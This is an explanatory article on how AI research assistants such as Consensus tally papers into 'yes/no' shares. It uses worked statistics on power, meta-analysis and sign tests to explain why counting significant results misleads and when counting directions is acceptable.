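# Vote counting of studies by AI research assistants

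## How AI research assistants turn papers into a verdict

An AI research assistant is a program that takes a question in ordinary language, searches an index of academic papers and uses a language model to write an answer with citations. Some of these assistants also sort the papers they find into "yes" and "no" and show the user the share on each side. Specialists in evidence synthesis, the practice of combining results from many studies, have long called this method vote counting, and it counts each study once, whatever its size or quality.

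Consensus, one of the more prominent assistants that do this, displays the shares in its Consensus Meter. In *Access to Consensus Pro via SMU Libraries*, the librarian Aaron Tay (2025) reports the Meter's result for the question "Does chess training causally improve academic performance in children?" Of 17 papers, it labelled 7 "yes" (41%), 2 "possibly" (12%), 4 "mixed" (24%) and 4 "no" (24%), with percentages rounded. Someone who glanced at this would probably conclude that chess helps a little, or that researchers are split. Tay then checked the kinds of study behind each label and found that none of the seven "yes" papers was "tier-one", the tool's tag for randomised controlled trials (experiments that assign people to a treatment by chance) and for reviews that pool many studies. The tier-one papers were among the more negative ones, and Tay concluded that the weight of the evidence points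 to no causal effect.

### From a question to a shortlist

OpenAI's *Consensus uses GPT‑5 and the Responses API to complete weeks of research* (2025), a promotional article about a customer, reports that Consensus has more than 8 million users and indexes more than 220 million papers. It also describes Scholar Agent, the design Consensus introduced in October 2025, which divides the work among four language-model agents. A Planning Agent breaks down the question and picks the next action. A Search Agent searches the paper index, the user's own library and the network of citations between papers. A Reading Agent interprets papers singly or in batches, and an Analysis Agent combines the results, chooses the visuals and writes the answer. Christian Salem, a co-founder of Consensus, argues that giving each agent a narrow job reduces errors. The system can also return no answer when no relevant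 study meets its quality threshold.

According to OSU Libraries' *Consensus AI Research Tool*, a guide for students and staff at Oregon State University, the Meter appears only when the user asks a yes/no question and at least five papers answer it directly. Clarkson University's *Consensus Tips 1* (2026) gives "Does caffeine improve memory?" as a question that will produce a Meter, and sets beside it a longer one about caffeine compared with prescription drugs in older adults with mild dementia. Even before the search runs, the short question has left out the dose, the people and the alternative, all of which a doctor would want to know. Papers that differ on all three can then count as answers to the same question.

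In Tay's other example, "Do certain personality traits influence career success?", the Meter gave 16 papers "yes" and one "mixed", which is 94% agreement. But the question is so loose that almost any positive result about any trait counts as a "yes". A paper on conscientiousness and salary supports a "yes", and so does a paper on extraversion and promotion, though neither confirms the other's finding.

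Consensus then searches two large open indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and its own crawl of the scholarly web. It combines keyword search with semantic search, which finds papers close in meaning even where the wording differs. According to Tay's *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus* (2025), the fullest outside account of the pipeline, the first pass keeps roughly the top 1,500 results. A second pass reorders them by how well they match the question and by "research strength", which is based on citation counts, recency and the journal's reputation. A last pass picks the papers that the model will summarise, at most 10 in Quick mode, 20 in Pro and 50 in Deep.

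In one Deep run that Tay describes, the system made 20 searches that returned 1,004 results, and following citations added 43 more. It dropped 333 records that were duplicates or lacked an abstract, then 141 that it scored as having low relevance. It kept 50 of the remaining 573 eligible papers. The other 523, about 91% of those eligible, did not contribute to the result.

Using only 50 of the 573 papers would not matter very much if the 50 were a fair sample. The share of "yes" papers in a random sample of 50 would be within about 13 percentage points of the share in the whole set 95% of the time. But the system takes the 50 top-ranked papers, which may not be representative. Citation counts are a particular worry because, as Tay points out, older papers with positive results often have more citations than the newer papers that refute them. The preference for recent papers has the opposite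 effect. It is hard to tell from outside which effect is stronger on a given question, because the company does not disclose how the final ranking works.

The shortlist also varies between runs. When Tay repeated the same Deep searches in Consensus minutes apart, the rankings changed slightly, though the top 10 to 20 papers overlapped strongly. According to the AI Search Evidence Wiki, a collection of findings on such tools, the rival assistant Elicit has also varied across repeated searches, and it misses papers that completed evidence-synthesis searches had found.

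Study quality matters at this stage. In an undated interview with the newsletter Cerebral Valley, the company says that it classifies study designs and ranks the more rigorous ones higher. These measures of quality are rough. A language model assigns the study design and can get it wrong, and even a correct label of "randomised trial" does not show whether the researchers ran the trial well. Tags such as "rigorous journal" rest on scores for the journal as a whole, and Tay objects that even the most rigorous journals publish weak papers and some that they later retract. A good trial probably still has a better chance of making the shortlist than a bad one, but it gets no extra weight in the count that follows.

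### From a paper to a label

The system next reads the papers it has kept, though often it has only their abstracts. Quick mode uses abstracts alone, according to the McGill Office for Science and Society's *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?* Pro and Deep can use the full text of open-access papers. Accounts differ on paywalled papers. According to McGill's article, the system reads them when the user has linked a university library, but Tay writes that the link only helps the user open the paper and doesn't let the software read it. Tay is probably right, because *AI for Academic Research*, a summary by the medical-education site LITFL of a Consensus representative's demonstration, lists three routes to full text (open access, deals with publishers, and documents that users supply), and a library subscription is not one of them.

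In fields where most papers are behind paywalls, including many of the social sciences, an assistant will often label a study from its abstract alone. An abstract normally reports the main result but seldom has room for the outcomes that did not change, the participants who dropped out or the checks that weakened the finding.

The model also extracts each paper's population, methods, sample size, outcomes and results, which the user can see in a table. These details are part of what a weighted summary would need, but when Tay reviewed the Meter in late 2025, it did not weight papers by quality or sample size. A study of 50 people moved the bar as far as a study of 5,000, and a tiny effect moved it as far as a large one.

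The Meter uses each paper's label. According to the reseller SoftwareOne's product listing, *Consensus*, the tool analyses the first 20 relevant papers and classes each as "yes", "no" or "possibly". The listing is undated and seems to describe an older version, since both Tay and Clarkson University's 2026 guide include a fourth label, "mixed". "Yes" and "no" are fairly clear, but the other two labels are ambiguous. "Possibly" could mean that the effect was small, that the researchers hedged, or that they studied mice. "Mixed" could mean that chess helped with arithmetic but not reading, or that it helped boys but not girls. Tay also points out that these labels are judgments the software extracts, and that the papers themselves report no such verdict. The company guarantees that every paper it cites exists, but it concedes, according to the McGill Office for Science and Society, that the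 model can still misread one.

The tally can also count the same data more than once. Deep Search removes duplicate records, but a systematic review and the trials inside it are separate records, and Consensus searches for both. If a review of eight trials makes the shortlist along with three of those eight, the same children can appear in the tally twice. This can also happen when one research group publishes two papers on the same set of pupils. Removing this double counting would require knowing which studies share data, and that information is usually in a paper's full text or reference list.

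The last step is division. The system adds up the labels and shows each as a percentage, and in a Deep report it also colours each citation in the text green, yellow, orange or red to match. Two things about the percentages are easy to miss. The denominator is much smaller than the search: the chess question ran in Deep mode, which can summarise 50 papers, and the Meter shows 17. Presumably the rest did not answer the question directly enough to get a label. And with 17 papers each one is worth about 6 percentage points, so if the model had read two of the "yes" papers as "mixed", the "yes" share would have dropped from 41% to 29% and "mixed" would have led the chart. At the minimum of five papers, a single changed label shifts the result by 20 points. Percentages hide this, because 41% looks the same whether it comes from 17 papers or 1,700. (The Analysis Agent writes its prose summary separately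 from all this arithmetic, and outside testers have found the two at odds.)

Consensus is not the only system that works this way. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes a program for clinicians that extracts claims from papers and sorts those bearing on a hypothesis into supportive, opposing and neutral. It then computes a "directional consensus score":

$$\text{score} = \frac{\max(S, O)}{S + O + N}$$

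Here $S$, $O$ and $N$ are the numbers of supportive, opposing and neutral claims, and the hypothesis gets the tag "supportive" whenever supportive claims outnumber opposing ones, even by one. If each chess paper made one claim, and "possibly" and "mixed" both counted as neutral, the score would be 7/17, or 0.41, and the tag would be "supportive". The program counts claims rather than papers, so a paper that makes four distinct claims can count four times. The rules also group claims of no effect with claims that the treatment lowers the outcome, so "chess does nothing" counts the same as "chess does harm". A separate stage of the program picks out the strongest individual claims, but their strength doesn't affect the score.

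### What a label leaves out of a single trial

An invented trial shows how much information is lost when a study is reduced to a "yes" or a "no". Suppose researchers randomly assign 100 of 200 children to a year of chess lessons, then give all 200 a maths test. Scores on the test have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15 points, and the chess group averages 3 points more than the other group.

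Those 3 points are the effect size. To compare trials that used different tests, researchers often divide the difference by the standard deviation. The result, Cohen's *d*, is 0.2 here, which is small by the usual rule of thumb.

Luck plays a part in the 3 points, since one group may simply have drawn the stronger pupils. The standard error measures how far an estimate of this kind typically strays from the truth for such reasons. For two groups of 100 it is

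$$15 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{100} + \tfrac{1}{100}} \approx 2.1 \text{ points.}$$

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from −1.2 to 7.2 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times and built an interval this way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect.

The interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant at the conventional 5% level. If chess had no effect, luck would produce a gap of 3 points or more, in either direction, in about 16% of such trials. For the result to be significant, that figure would have to be below 5%. The abstract would probably report "no significant effect", and a model that read the abstract would quite likely assign a "no". But the trial has not shown that chess is useless, because a benefit of 7 points fits the data about as well as a slight harm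 does.

The trial was too small to reliably detect a real effect. Power is the probability that a study gets a significant result when a real effect of a given size exists. If chess adds 3 points, a trial with 100 children in each group has a power of about 29%, so roughly seven in ten such trials would miss the effect. Reaching the customary 80% would take about 393 children in each group. Conversely, a trial with 20,000 children in each group could find a gain of half a point, with an interval from 0.2 to 0.8. That result would be highly significant and count as a "yes", even though the gain would be too small to be of use to any school. LITFL warns readers of the Meter that a "supportive" paper may report an association too small to matter to patients, and that a "negative" one may only have been underpowered.

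Now add a second trial, with 400 children in each group and a difference of 4 points. Its standard error is about 1.1 and its interval runs from 1.9 to 6.1, so this one is significant. A tally of the two trials stands at one "yes" and one "no", although their estimates are a single point apart. A meta-analysis combines the effect sizes themselves and usually gives the more precise studies more weight. In the simplest version each trial's weight is one divided by the square of its standard error. The larger trial then counts four times as much as the smaller, and the combined estimate is 3.8 points, with an interval from 1.9 to 5.7. (This version assumes that both trials estimate the same underlying effect, which in practice is often doubtful.)

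A meta-analysis can be no better than the set of studies it includes, so researchers normally do one as part of a systematic review, which finds, selects and appraises studies by methods fixed and stated in advance. The appraisal covers risk of bias, the degree to which a study's design or conduct could have pushed its result away from the truth. A trial in which the chess teachers also marked the maths tests would have a high risk of bias. Deep Search resembles a systematic review mostly on the surface. It produces much the same kind of flow diagram, with counts of the papers it found and removed, but it chooses its searches as it goes, and Tay doubts that a second researcher could repeat them and get the same 50 papers.

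### Three things that "consensus" can mean

Calling the result a consensus adds another ambiguity, because the word ordinarily refers to agreement among people. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) traces it to a Latin term for concord, agreement and assent, and says that people can assess some forms of consensus only qualitatively but can measure others by voting, subject to the limits of all voting methods.

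The Meter shows the percentage of papers labelled "yes", out of those that one search retrieved and one model could label. It counts papers, not researchers' opinions, so a research group that publishes six papers on chess gets up to six labels, and a psychologist who has read the whole literature but written nothing on it gets none.

Expert agreement is measured separately from the share of papers that support a claim, by surveying experts or reading the statements and guidelines of their professional bodies. The two can differ because believers and doubters do not publish at the same rate. The McGill Office for Science and Society notes that much of the pushback against pseudoscience appears in blogs, podcasts and magazines, outside the academic literature. Few scientists who think ear acupuncture is implausible will spend a year on a trial of it. The people who run the trials are more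 likely to expect it to work, and an assistant finds their papers.

The third meaning is the strength of the evidence, or how confident the existing studies allow us to be that an effect is real and about as large as they suggest. This depends on how precise and well designed the studies are, and how consistent their results are. Ten small trials with the same flaw can all reach the same answer, which makes the share 100% even though the evidence is weak. A single very large and careful trial can come close to settling a question, but it can't produce a Meter, which needs five papers.

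In the chess example, the first and third meanings give different answers. "Yes" was the most common label, but the better-designed studies tended towards "no". The display contains no information about the second meaning, because no one asked the experts.

The vote count, expert opinion and the strength of the evidence are related. Where a treatment has a large effect and most of the studies are decent, most papers will report the effect, most experts will know of it and the evidence will be strong. A lopsided count is then a fair sign of the other two. People who defend a tally as a first look rely on cases like this, while people who reject it think such cases are too few or too hard to tell apart from the rest. They disagree about what a reader may infer about expert opinion or the quality of the evidence when 41% of the retrieved papers carry a "yes", or when 94% do.

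## The case against counting significant results

*Accumulating evidence* (Light and Smith, 1971) described how reviewers usually counted studies, long before software did it for them. The reviewer sorts the studies into those that found a statistically significant positive effect, a significant negative effect or no significant effect. The reviewer then reports the largest group's result as the finding of the whole literature. If 12 of 30 trials of a treatment found a significant benefit, 1 found a significant harm and 17 found no significant effect, the reviewer would conclude that the treatment does not work.

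An assistant comes close to this rule whenever it labels a paper "no" because the abstract reports no significant effect. The match is not exact, since the Consensus Meter has no published threshold for a "yes", and "possibly" and "mixed" leave room for judgment. *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods* (McKenzie and Brennan, 2024), a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook that guides systematic reviews in health care, classes counts based on significance as "unacceptable". It also rejects counts based on subjective rules, which mix direction, significance and size, so the room for judgment does little to help the Consensus Meter's case. The chapter allows only counts of direction. Even people who favor counting tend to reject the 1971 rule. *Vote-Counting Procedures In Meta-Analysis* (Bushman and Wang, 2009) defends more refined ways of counting, but agrees with critics who call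 the conventional one "crude, flawed, and worthless".

### Why more studies can make the answer worse

Much of the hostility to vote counting goes back to *Vote-counting methods in research synthesis* (1980), in which Hedges and Olkin worked out the rule's statistical properties. Surveying Olkin's work in *Multivariate Meta-Analysis*, Becker (2007) writes that with vote counting "more evidence can lead to poorer decisions".

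Suppose $k$ studies test the same real, positive effect, and each independently has the same probability $p$ of a significant positive result. This $p$ is the power of each study, apart from a tiny chance of a significant result in the wrong direction. The number of "yes" votes, $X$, follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $k$ tosses of a biased coin.

To be the fullest of three groups, the "yes" group must contain more than a third of the studies. So the most lenient version of the rule declares an effect whenever the "yes" share is above a third, and its chance of detecting the effect is

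$$P(\text{detect}) = \sum_{j > k/3} \binom{k}{j}\, p^{\,j}(1-p)^{k-j}.$$

The "yes" share, $X/k$, has an average of $p$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/k}$. As $k$ grows the standard deviation shrinks, and the share settles closer and closer to $p$. If $p$ is below one third, the share settles on the wrong side of the line. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any quantity can stray far from its average, gives

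$$P(\text{detect}) \le \frac{p(1-p)}{k\left(\tfrac{1}{3}-p\right)^2} \qquad \text{for } p < \tfrac{1}{3},$$

and the right-hand side goes to zero as $k$ grows. (The true probability falls much faster than this bound.) Statisticians call a method inconsistent if unlimited data would not lead it to the right answer, and Viechtbauer (2016) applies the word to vote counting in a lecture on meta-analysis.

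The proof applies even to well-run, honestly reported studies, as long as their samples are small relative to the effect being studied.

One third is also too low a threshold. When an effect is real and positive, almost no study finds a significant negative effect, so in practice there are two groups, and the "yes" group needs about half the studies to win. This is presumably why Friedman, another critic of the method, warned that a vote count will probably mislead if most studies in an area have power below 0.5. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, a critique of one particular vote count, quotes this warning.

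### Thirty small trials

Suppose a treatment truly raises some outcome by 0.3 standard deviations, which would be 4.5 points on the maths test in the earlier chess example. Each trial has 20 people in each of its two groups, so by the formula used for the chess trial, its standard error is about 0.316 standard deviations. A result is significant at the 5% level if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or about 0.62 standard deviations. The true effect is less than half that, so each trial has only about a 0.156 chance of a significant result. This probability is the trial's power.

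With 5 such trials, the lenient rule needs 2 "yes" votes and finds the effect about 18% of the time. With 30, it needs 11 and finds the effect about 0.4% of the time. A meta-analysis of the same trials, by contrast, becomes more precise as trials are added. Since the trials are all the same size, pooling them means averaging their estimates, and the standard error of the average is $0.316/\sqrt{k}$.

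| Trials | Chance that the count finds the effect | Chance that the pooled result is significant | 95% interval to expect from pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 56% | 0.02 to 0.58 |
| 10 | 5.7% | 85% | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| 20 | 2.7% | 99% | 0.16 to 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.4% | 99.9% | 0.19 to 0.41 |
| 50 | 0.1% | over 99.9% | 0.21 to 0.39 |

The pooled standard error for 30 trials is about 0.058, the same as for a single trial of 1,200 people. *Power analysis for random‐effects meta‐analysis* shows that when all the studies estimate one common effect, as they do here, the pooled test has more power than any of the individual studies.

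If the "yes" group must be the largest, the count detects the effect even less often, about 3% of the time with 5 trials and about two times in a million with 30.

The problem shown in the proof also affects an assistant that displays shares without declaring a winner. Song and Tseng (2014), in *Hypothesis setting and order statistic for robust genomic meta-analysis*, note that the share of significant studies converges to the power of a single study, which is about 16% here. Retrieving 50 papers instead of 10 would make the displayed share more stable, but it would still mostly reflect how many people each team could afford to recruit. On average, about 5 of the 30 trials would get a "yes", and a user who saw 17% "yes" and 83% "no" would conclude that the treatment fails. The clinicians' program described earlier, which groups claims of no effect with claims of a reduction, would tag the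 hypothesis as opposed, with a directional consensus score of 0.83.

The same tally, 5 of 30, is fairly strong evidence that the treatment works, provided these are all the trials ever run. If the treatment had no effect, about 2.5% of trials would find a significant benefit by chance, which is less than one trial in 30. Five or more would occur in fewer than one in a thousand sets of 30 trials. The error is to compare the share of significant results with a third or a half instead of with the one in 40 expected from a useless treatment.

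The assumption that all 30 trials share one true effect favours the meta-analysis and is false in many fields. *Vote Counting Is Dead (Except When It Isn’t)*, an article about the method's continued use in ecology, simulates 30 studies whose true effects average 0.3 but vary with a standard deviation of 0.4. Adding that much variation to the trials here raises the chance of a significant positive result to about 27%, because some trials study a much larger effect. Vote counting does better than it did with a single shared effect, but its chance of finding the average effect still falls as trials accumulate, from 40% with 5 trials to 15% with 30. The meta-analysis's expected pooled interval widens to 0.12–0.48, which still excludes zero.

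### How common low power is

The 16% power in the thirty-trial example would be above average in political science. Reaching 80% power requires an effect at least 2.8 times the standard error, and in that example the ratio is 0.95. In *Quantitative Political Science Research is Greatly Underpowered*, Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues (2022) collected 16,649 hypothesis tests from 351 meta-analyses. They treated the average effect in the relevant meta-analysis as the true effect and calculated each test's chance of detecting it, given the test's standard error. The median power of these tests was about 10%. About a fifth reached 50% and a tenth reached 80%. These figures come from the most generous of the team's three ways of estimating the true effects.

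Specialists had not expected this. The team also surveyed 131 political methodologists, who guessed on average that 66% of tests had at least 50% power and 43% had at least 80%. If people who study research methods are that inaccurate, users of a research assistant are unlikely to guess correctly how much power the studies summarised in a coloured bar had.

A low median power in such surveys could partly mean that political scientists often test for effects that barely exist, because almost any study has low power to detect an effect close to zero. Arel-Bundock and colleagues checked how much their result depended on small effects by multiplying every estimated effect by five. A third of the tests still fell short of 50% power. This check helps but can't settle the matter, because an effect of zero stays zero when multiplied by five.

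Statistical power looks somewhat higher in neuroscience but is still below the one-third threshold. *Power failure* (2013), by Button, Ioannidis and colleagues, found a median power of 21% across 730 studies from 49 meta-analyses, according to the site Replication Index. The site argues that newer ways of estimating power justify re-examining this result.

Power varies a lot between topics, which these medians don't show. Median power was below 10% in most of the 351 political-science meta-analyses but above 80% in a substantial share. The proof therefore applies to many literatures but not to others, and a user can't tell from a tally whether it applies to the one they are looking at.

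Published results also contain more "yes" votes than power alone can explain. Of the political-science tests, 7,775 (47%) were significant. Even if every test had the highest power that the survey's figures allow, the expected share would be only about 38%. Some of the excess probably comes from selective reporting, since the results bunch just above the usual significance thresholds. Low power reduces the number of significant results for a real effect, while selective reporting inflates it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

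### What a non-significant result is evidence for

The rule goes wrong because it counts "not significant" as a vote for "no effect", when such a result from a small trial, like the first chess trial, is closer to an abstention. In the thirty-trial literature, even a trial whose estimate exactly matched the true effect of 0.3 would count as a "no". A trial there needs an estimate of at least 0.62, about double the true effect, to count as a "yes", and the trials that meet this threshold will overestimate the effect by a factor of about 2.6 on average. Arel-Bundock and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data, where the median estimate among significant results with the expected sign was 3.0 times the average effect from its meta-analysis.

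*Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* gives a real example of an ambiguous "no". The paper criticises a 2019 review by Endsley of how well measures of situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening around them) predict performance. The studies were small, with a median of 24 participants. At that size, a correlation of 0.33, medium by the usual rule of thumb, is not significant, and its confidence interval runs from −0.08 to 0.65.

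A trial with 5,000 people per arm and an estimate of 0.01 would be evidence against an effect, because its interval, from about −0.03 to 0.05, rules out any benefit near 0.3. A tally counts this trial the same way as the one with 20 people per arm, and either trial's abstract might report "no significant difference".

Vote counting can make a reader less confident in an effect as early as the second study, even when that study supports the effect. *Why vote-counting is bad*, a textbook section, describes three hypothetical trials of ibuprofen for depressive symptoms, all of which find a reduction of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Only the largest is significant. Someone who had read that trial and then read the other two should become more confident in the drug, since three independent estimates agree. Someone counting votes would become less confident, because the count would go from one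 study in favor to one in favor and two against.

Counting significant results can also make consistent studies appear to conflict. Del Re, in *The Vote Counting Trap*, simulates studies of 68 people drawn from one population with a true correlation of 0.22. Each study has a power of a little under one half, so about half of them produce a significant result. Most readers would call this conflicting evidence and ask for more research, and a reviewer might try to explain the split by the participants' age or country. But every study measured the same thing in the same way, and their results differ only by chance.

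A "no effect" verdict from the count therefore provides very little information. In the thirty-trial literature, the lenient rule returns that verdict 99.6% of the time when the effect is 0.3 standard deviations and practically always when there is no effect, so the verdict barely helps distinguish the two cases. A "yes" verdict is much more informative, because a useless treatment would almost never produce 11 significant benefits out of 30 if every trial were reported and each contributed one result.

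The condition that each trial contributes one result matters for software that labels whole papers. Endsley's review counted a paper as favourable if at least one of its correlations was significant. The critique estimates that a typical study in that collection had a 41% chance of finding any single correlation significant. With three correlations per paper, and treating them as independent, the chance that at least one is significant is

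$$1-(1-0.41)^3 \approx 0.79.$$

The same arithmetic applies when there is no real effect. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, a paper that reports ten independent outcomes has about a 40% chance of at least one. A language model that looks for a positive finding in an abstract could easily work like Endsley's rule, particularly as researchers tend to put their significant outcomes there. The label would then depend partly on how many outcomes the researchers measured.

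### What remains when the studies are large

Counting significant results does work for detecting an effect when the studies are big enough, and McKenzie and Brennan themselves make an exception for large studies of effects that are at least moderate in size. But the rule itself is partly at fault for the problems described above, so they can't all be blamed on small studies.

A trial needs about 175 people per arm, instead of 20, to have 80% power to detect an effect of 0.3. With 5 such trials the lenient rule finds the effect 99.3% of the time, and with 30 it fails less than once in ten million. If "yes" has to be the largest group, the chance of success is still 94% with 5 trials and 99.98% with 30. The Hedges and Olkin result is not a problem for a literature like this. More studies now help, because the share of significant results settles at 80%, well above any threshold a reviewer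 would use.

Counting can still waste a lot of information in studies of decent size. Song and Tseng simulated ten studies of 10,000 genes, each comparing 50 cases with 50 controls. Where a gene truly differed between the groups, the difference was 0.5 to 1 standard deviations. The aim was to find the roughly 500 genes that differed in at least six of the ten studies. Vote counting picked out 234 on average, nearly all of them correctly, so it missed more than half. Song and Tseng's own method uses each gene's sixth-smallest p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect) instead of applying a fixed cut-off to each study. It picked out about 620 genes, but about 18% of those differed in fewer than six studies.

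A more basic objection is that a count cannot recover the size of the effect, however large the studies are. The earlier chess trial, with 20,000 children in each group, was significant despite a trivial gain, and the same can happen in every trial in a literature. Imagine three literatures of 30 trials each. In the first, the true effect is 0.8 standard deviations and each trial has 25 people per arm. In the second, the effect is 0.3, with 175 per arm. In the third, it is 0.03, with about 17,400 per arm. Every trial has about 80% power, so each literature should produce about 24 "yes" votes and 6 nonsignificant results. On the maths test, the effects would be 12 points, 4.5 points and less than half a point. A school would want to know which of these gains to expect, but the tally would be 80% "yes" in all three cases.

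Because the share of significant results depends on sample size, funding larger trials can also change the vote count even if the treatment's effect stays the same. *Testing for Underpowered Literatures* (2024) gives research funders a way to estimate how much larger the share of significant results would have been if every experiment in a collection had used a larger sample. In the worked example, quadrupling each trial's size to 80 people per arm would raise the expected "yes" share from 16% to 47%. On the display, this shift from mostly "no" to a nearly even split would look like a change in scientific opinion about the treatment.

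Good studies also appear to disagree. At 80% power, five trials of a real effect will all be significant only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The rest of the time, the tally will include at least one "no", and an even-handed summary may well discuss that trial as "conflicting". Thirty such trials would all be significant only about once in 800 times, so a set of 30 significant results is reason to suspect that some results are missing.

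The reply that the count can be trusted when the studies are well powered has another problem, probably the most serious in practice. Power depends on the true effect, which is what the reader is trying to find out. A trial with 175 people per arm has 80% power if the effect is 0.3 but only about 16% if it is 0.1, and the reader can't tell which from the total of "yes" votes. To judge whether a literature is well powered, someone has to collect the studies' effect sizes and standard errors and estimate the effect, as Arel-Bundock and colleagues did. Anyone who has those numbers can pool them directly and doesn't need the count. Bushman and Wang likewise recommend that reviewers use effect sizes wherever a study reports enough to calculate one, and count only the studies that don't.

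## When counting studies is legitimate

A direction count records only which side of zero each study's estimate falls on, so it avoids the main fault of a significance count, which is treating "not significant" as a vote against an effect. A trial with 20 people per group and an estimated benefit of 0.3 standard deviations counts as a vote for the treatment, whether or not the result is significant. In their Cochrane Handbook chapter, McKenzie and Brennan list direction counts among the "acceptable" methods for reviewers who cannot combine effect sizes.

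### Cochrane's conditions

Counting studies is legitimate only when they report just the direction of an effect, or report effects in forms that the reviewer can't convert to a common scale. The reviewer should first try to calculate or estimate the missing numbers. Differences between the studies are a weak reason for counting, since McKenzie and Brennan argue that studies too different to average are also too different to count. When there are major concerns about bias in the evidence, they recommend presenting the individual results in tables and plots, without any synthesis.

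A reviewer who counts studies should take one result from each, chosen by a rule fixed in advance, and classify it by direction alone. They should then compare the number of results in each direction and report the counts alongside any available effect sizes. The Consensus Meter does not meet these conditions, since "possibly" and "mixed" are not directions and a "no" may mean only "not significant".

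A direction count answers the question "is there any evidence of an effect?", whereas a meta-analysis estimates how large the effect is on average. Campbell, McKenzie and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesis without meta-analysis (SWiM) in systematic reviews*, ask reviewers to word their conclusions to match the question their method answers. SWiM is a nine-item reporting checklist for reviews of treatments and other interventions that do not pool effect sizes, which by the team's estimate is 32% of such reviews in health. Reviewers must state:

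- how they grouped the studies, and any later change to the groups;
- the common measure they used, such as direction;
- the method of synthesis and the reason for choosing it;
- any rule for giving some studies priority;
- how they looked for reasons why results differ;
- how they judged the certainty of the evidence;
- how they chose to display the data;
- the finding for each comparison, with the studies behind it;
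- the limits that the method places on the conclusion.

Reviewers often left out even basic information about their methods. *Lack of transparency in reporting narrative synthesis of quantitative data* examined 75 reviews that summarised numerical results in words alone, and 71 of them did not describe how they did so. A reader of such a review can't tell whether "most studies found a benefit" refers to the direction of effects, to statistically significant results or to the reviewer's impression. McKenzie and Brennan classify such phrases as informal vote counting.

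### The sign test

A reviewer who has counted directions can use a sign test to check whether the split could easily be luck. If a treatment has no effect in any study, each estimate is as likely to fall above zero as below it, like a coin toss. Suppose 12 of 14 estimates favour the treatment. The chance of a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, is

$$p = 2\sum_{j=12}^{14}\binom{14}{j}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{14} = \frac{2\,(91+14+1)}{16{,}384} \approx 0.013.$$

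In the thirty-trial literature described earlier, the true effect is slightly smaller than each trial's standard error. Each estimate therefore has about an 83% chance of being positive, so about 25 of the 30 should be positive. The sign test is significant at the 5% level if at least 21 are positive, which happens about 98% of the time. With the same trials, the significance count detects the effect 0.4% of the time.

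The sign test does much better than counting significant results because any real benefit, however small, pushes the chance of a positive estimate above one half. The share of positive estimates therefore settles above one half as trials accumulate. The share of significant results can stay on the wrong side of its cutoff however many trials there are.

Still, the sign test wastes information, and this matters most when there are few studies. With 10 of these trials, it detects the effect about 47% of the time, compared with 85% for pooling the estimates. With five, which is also the minimum number of papers for a Consensus Meter, it can never detect the effect at the 5% level, because even a unanimous result gives a p-value of 0.0625.

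Some studies also drop out of the count because nobody reported the direction of their effect. McKenzie and Brennan illustrate the method with invented data from 15 trials of midwife-led care. Three trials report only that the result was not significant, so the reviewer can count just 12. Ten of these favour midwife-led care, which gives a p-value of 0.039. The example supplies the three missing directions elsewhere, and including them changes little (12 of 15, p = 0.035). Missing directions may matter more in real literatures. If researchers mention the direction of a nonsignificant result mostly when it is the one they hoped for, the remaining directions will lean towards the treatment. This bias would especially affect an assistant that reads only abstracts.

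### What the sign test cannot show

A direction count is no better than a significance count at showing the size of the effect. If the true effect were a tenth as large as the one in the thirty-trial literature, but each trial had 2,000 people per group, about 25 of 30 estimates would still be positive. A reviewer could roughly estimate the effect size from "25 of 30" only if they also knew the sample sizes.

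The sign test also cannot distinguish a real effect from a bias that the studies share. Suppose a treatment does nothing, but teachers who know which children received it mark them slightly too generously, which adds 0.1 standard deviations to every trial's estimate. With 20 children per group, a set of 30 such trials would pass the test in the treatment's favour about a quarter of the time. With 175 per group, it would pass about 97% of the time, because larger trials measure the bias more precisely. A pooled estimate would contain the same bias, but it would at least show that the apparent effect was small.

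The midwife data show some sign of this problem. All four trials with a high risk of bias favour midwife-led care, with odds ratios between 1.5 and 2.3. The odds ratio is the odds of being satisfied with midwife-led care divided by the odds with other care, so 1 means no difference. In the five trials with a low risk of bias, the odds ratios range from 0.90 to 1.23.

Researchers also dispute whether the sign test is valid at all. In *Misuse of the sign test in narrative synthesis of evidence*, Nikolakopoulos (2020) points out that the binomial distribution requires every study to have the same chance of a positive estimate. When effects exist, that chance depends on each study's size and true effect. In one example, seven of 12 studies have positive true effects, and each has a 55% chance of a positive estimate. The other five have negative true effects, and each has a 5% chance. The test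 then indicates a negative effect 12.6% of the time and a positive effect less than 0.1% of the time, although most of the true effects are positive.

Nikolakopoulos concedes that the examples are extreme, and one could argue that the average effect in this one really is negative. The p-value also remains valid despite the objection. If there is no effect in any study, every unbiased estimate is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever the study's size, so a small p-value is still evidence of an effect in at least one study. But the count doesn't reliably estimate the share of studies with a true benefit. In the thirty-trial literature, all 30 true effects are positive, yet a count of 25 out of 30 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 93%, which excludes the correct answer of 100%. Reviewers should probably report the p-value and leave out the interval, although Cochrane's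 guidance suggests giving both.

### The effect direction plot

*The effect direction plot revisited* (Hilton Boon and Thomson, 2020) describes a display that includes much of the information a bare count leaves out. Each study has a row, and each type of outcome, such as respiratory health, has a column. An arrow in each cell points up for improvement, down for deterioration or sideways for unclear or conflicting results. The arrow's size shows how many people the study included, and the row's colour shows the study's quality. If a study measured several related outcomes, the arrow points up or down only when at least 70% of them changed in that direction.

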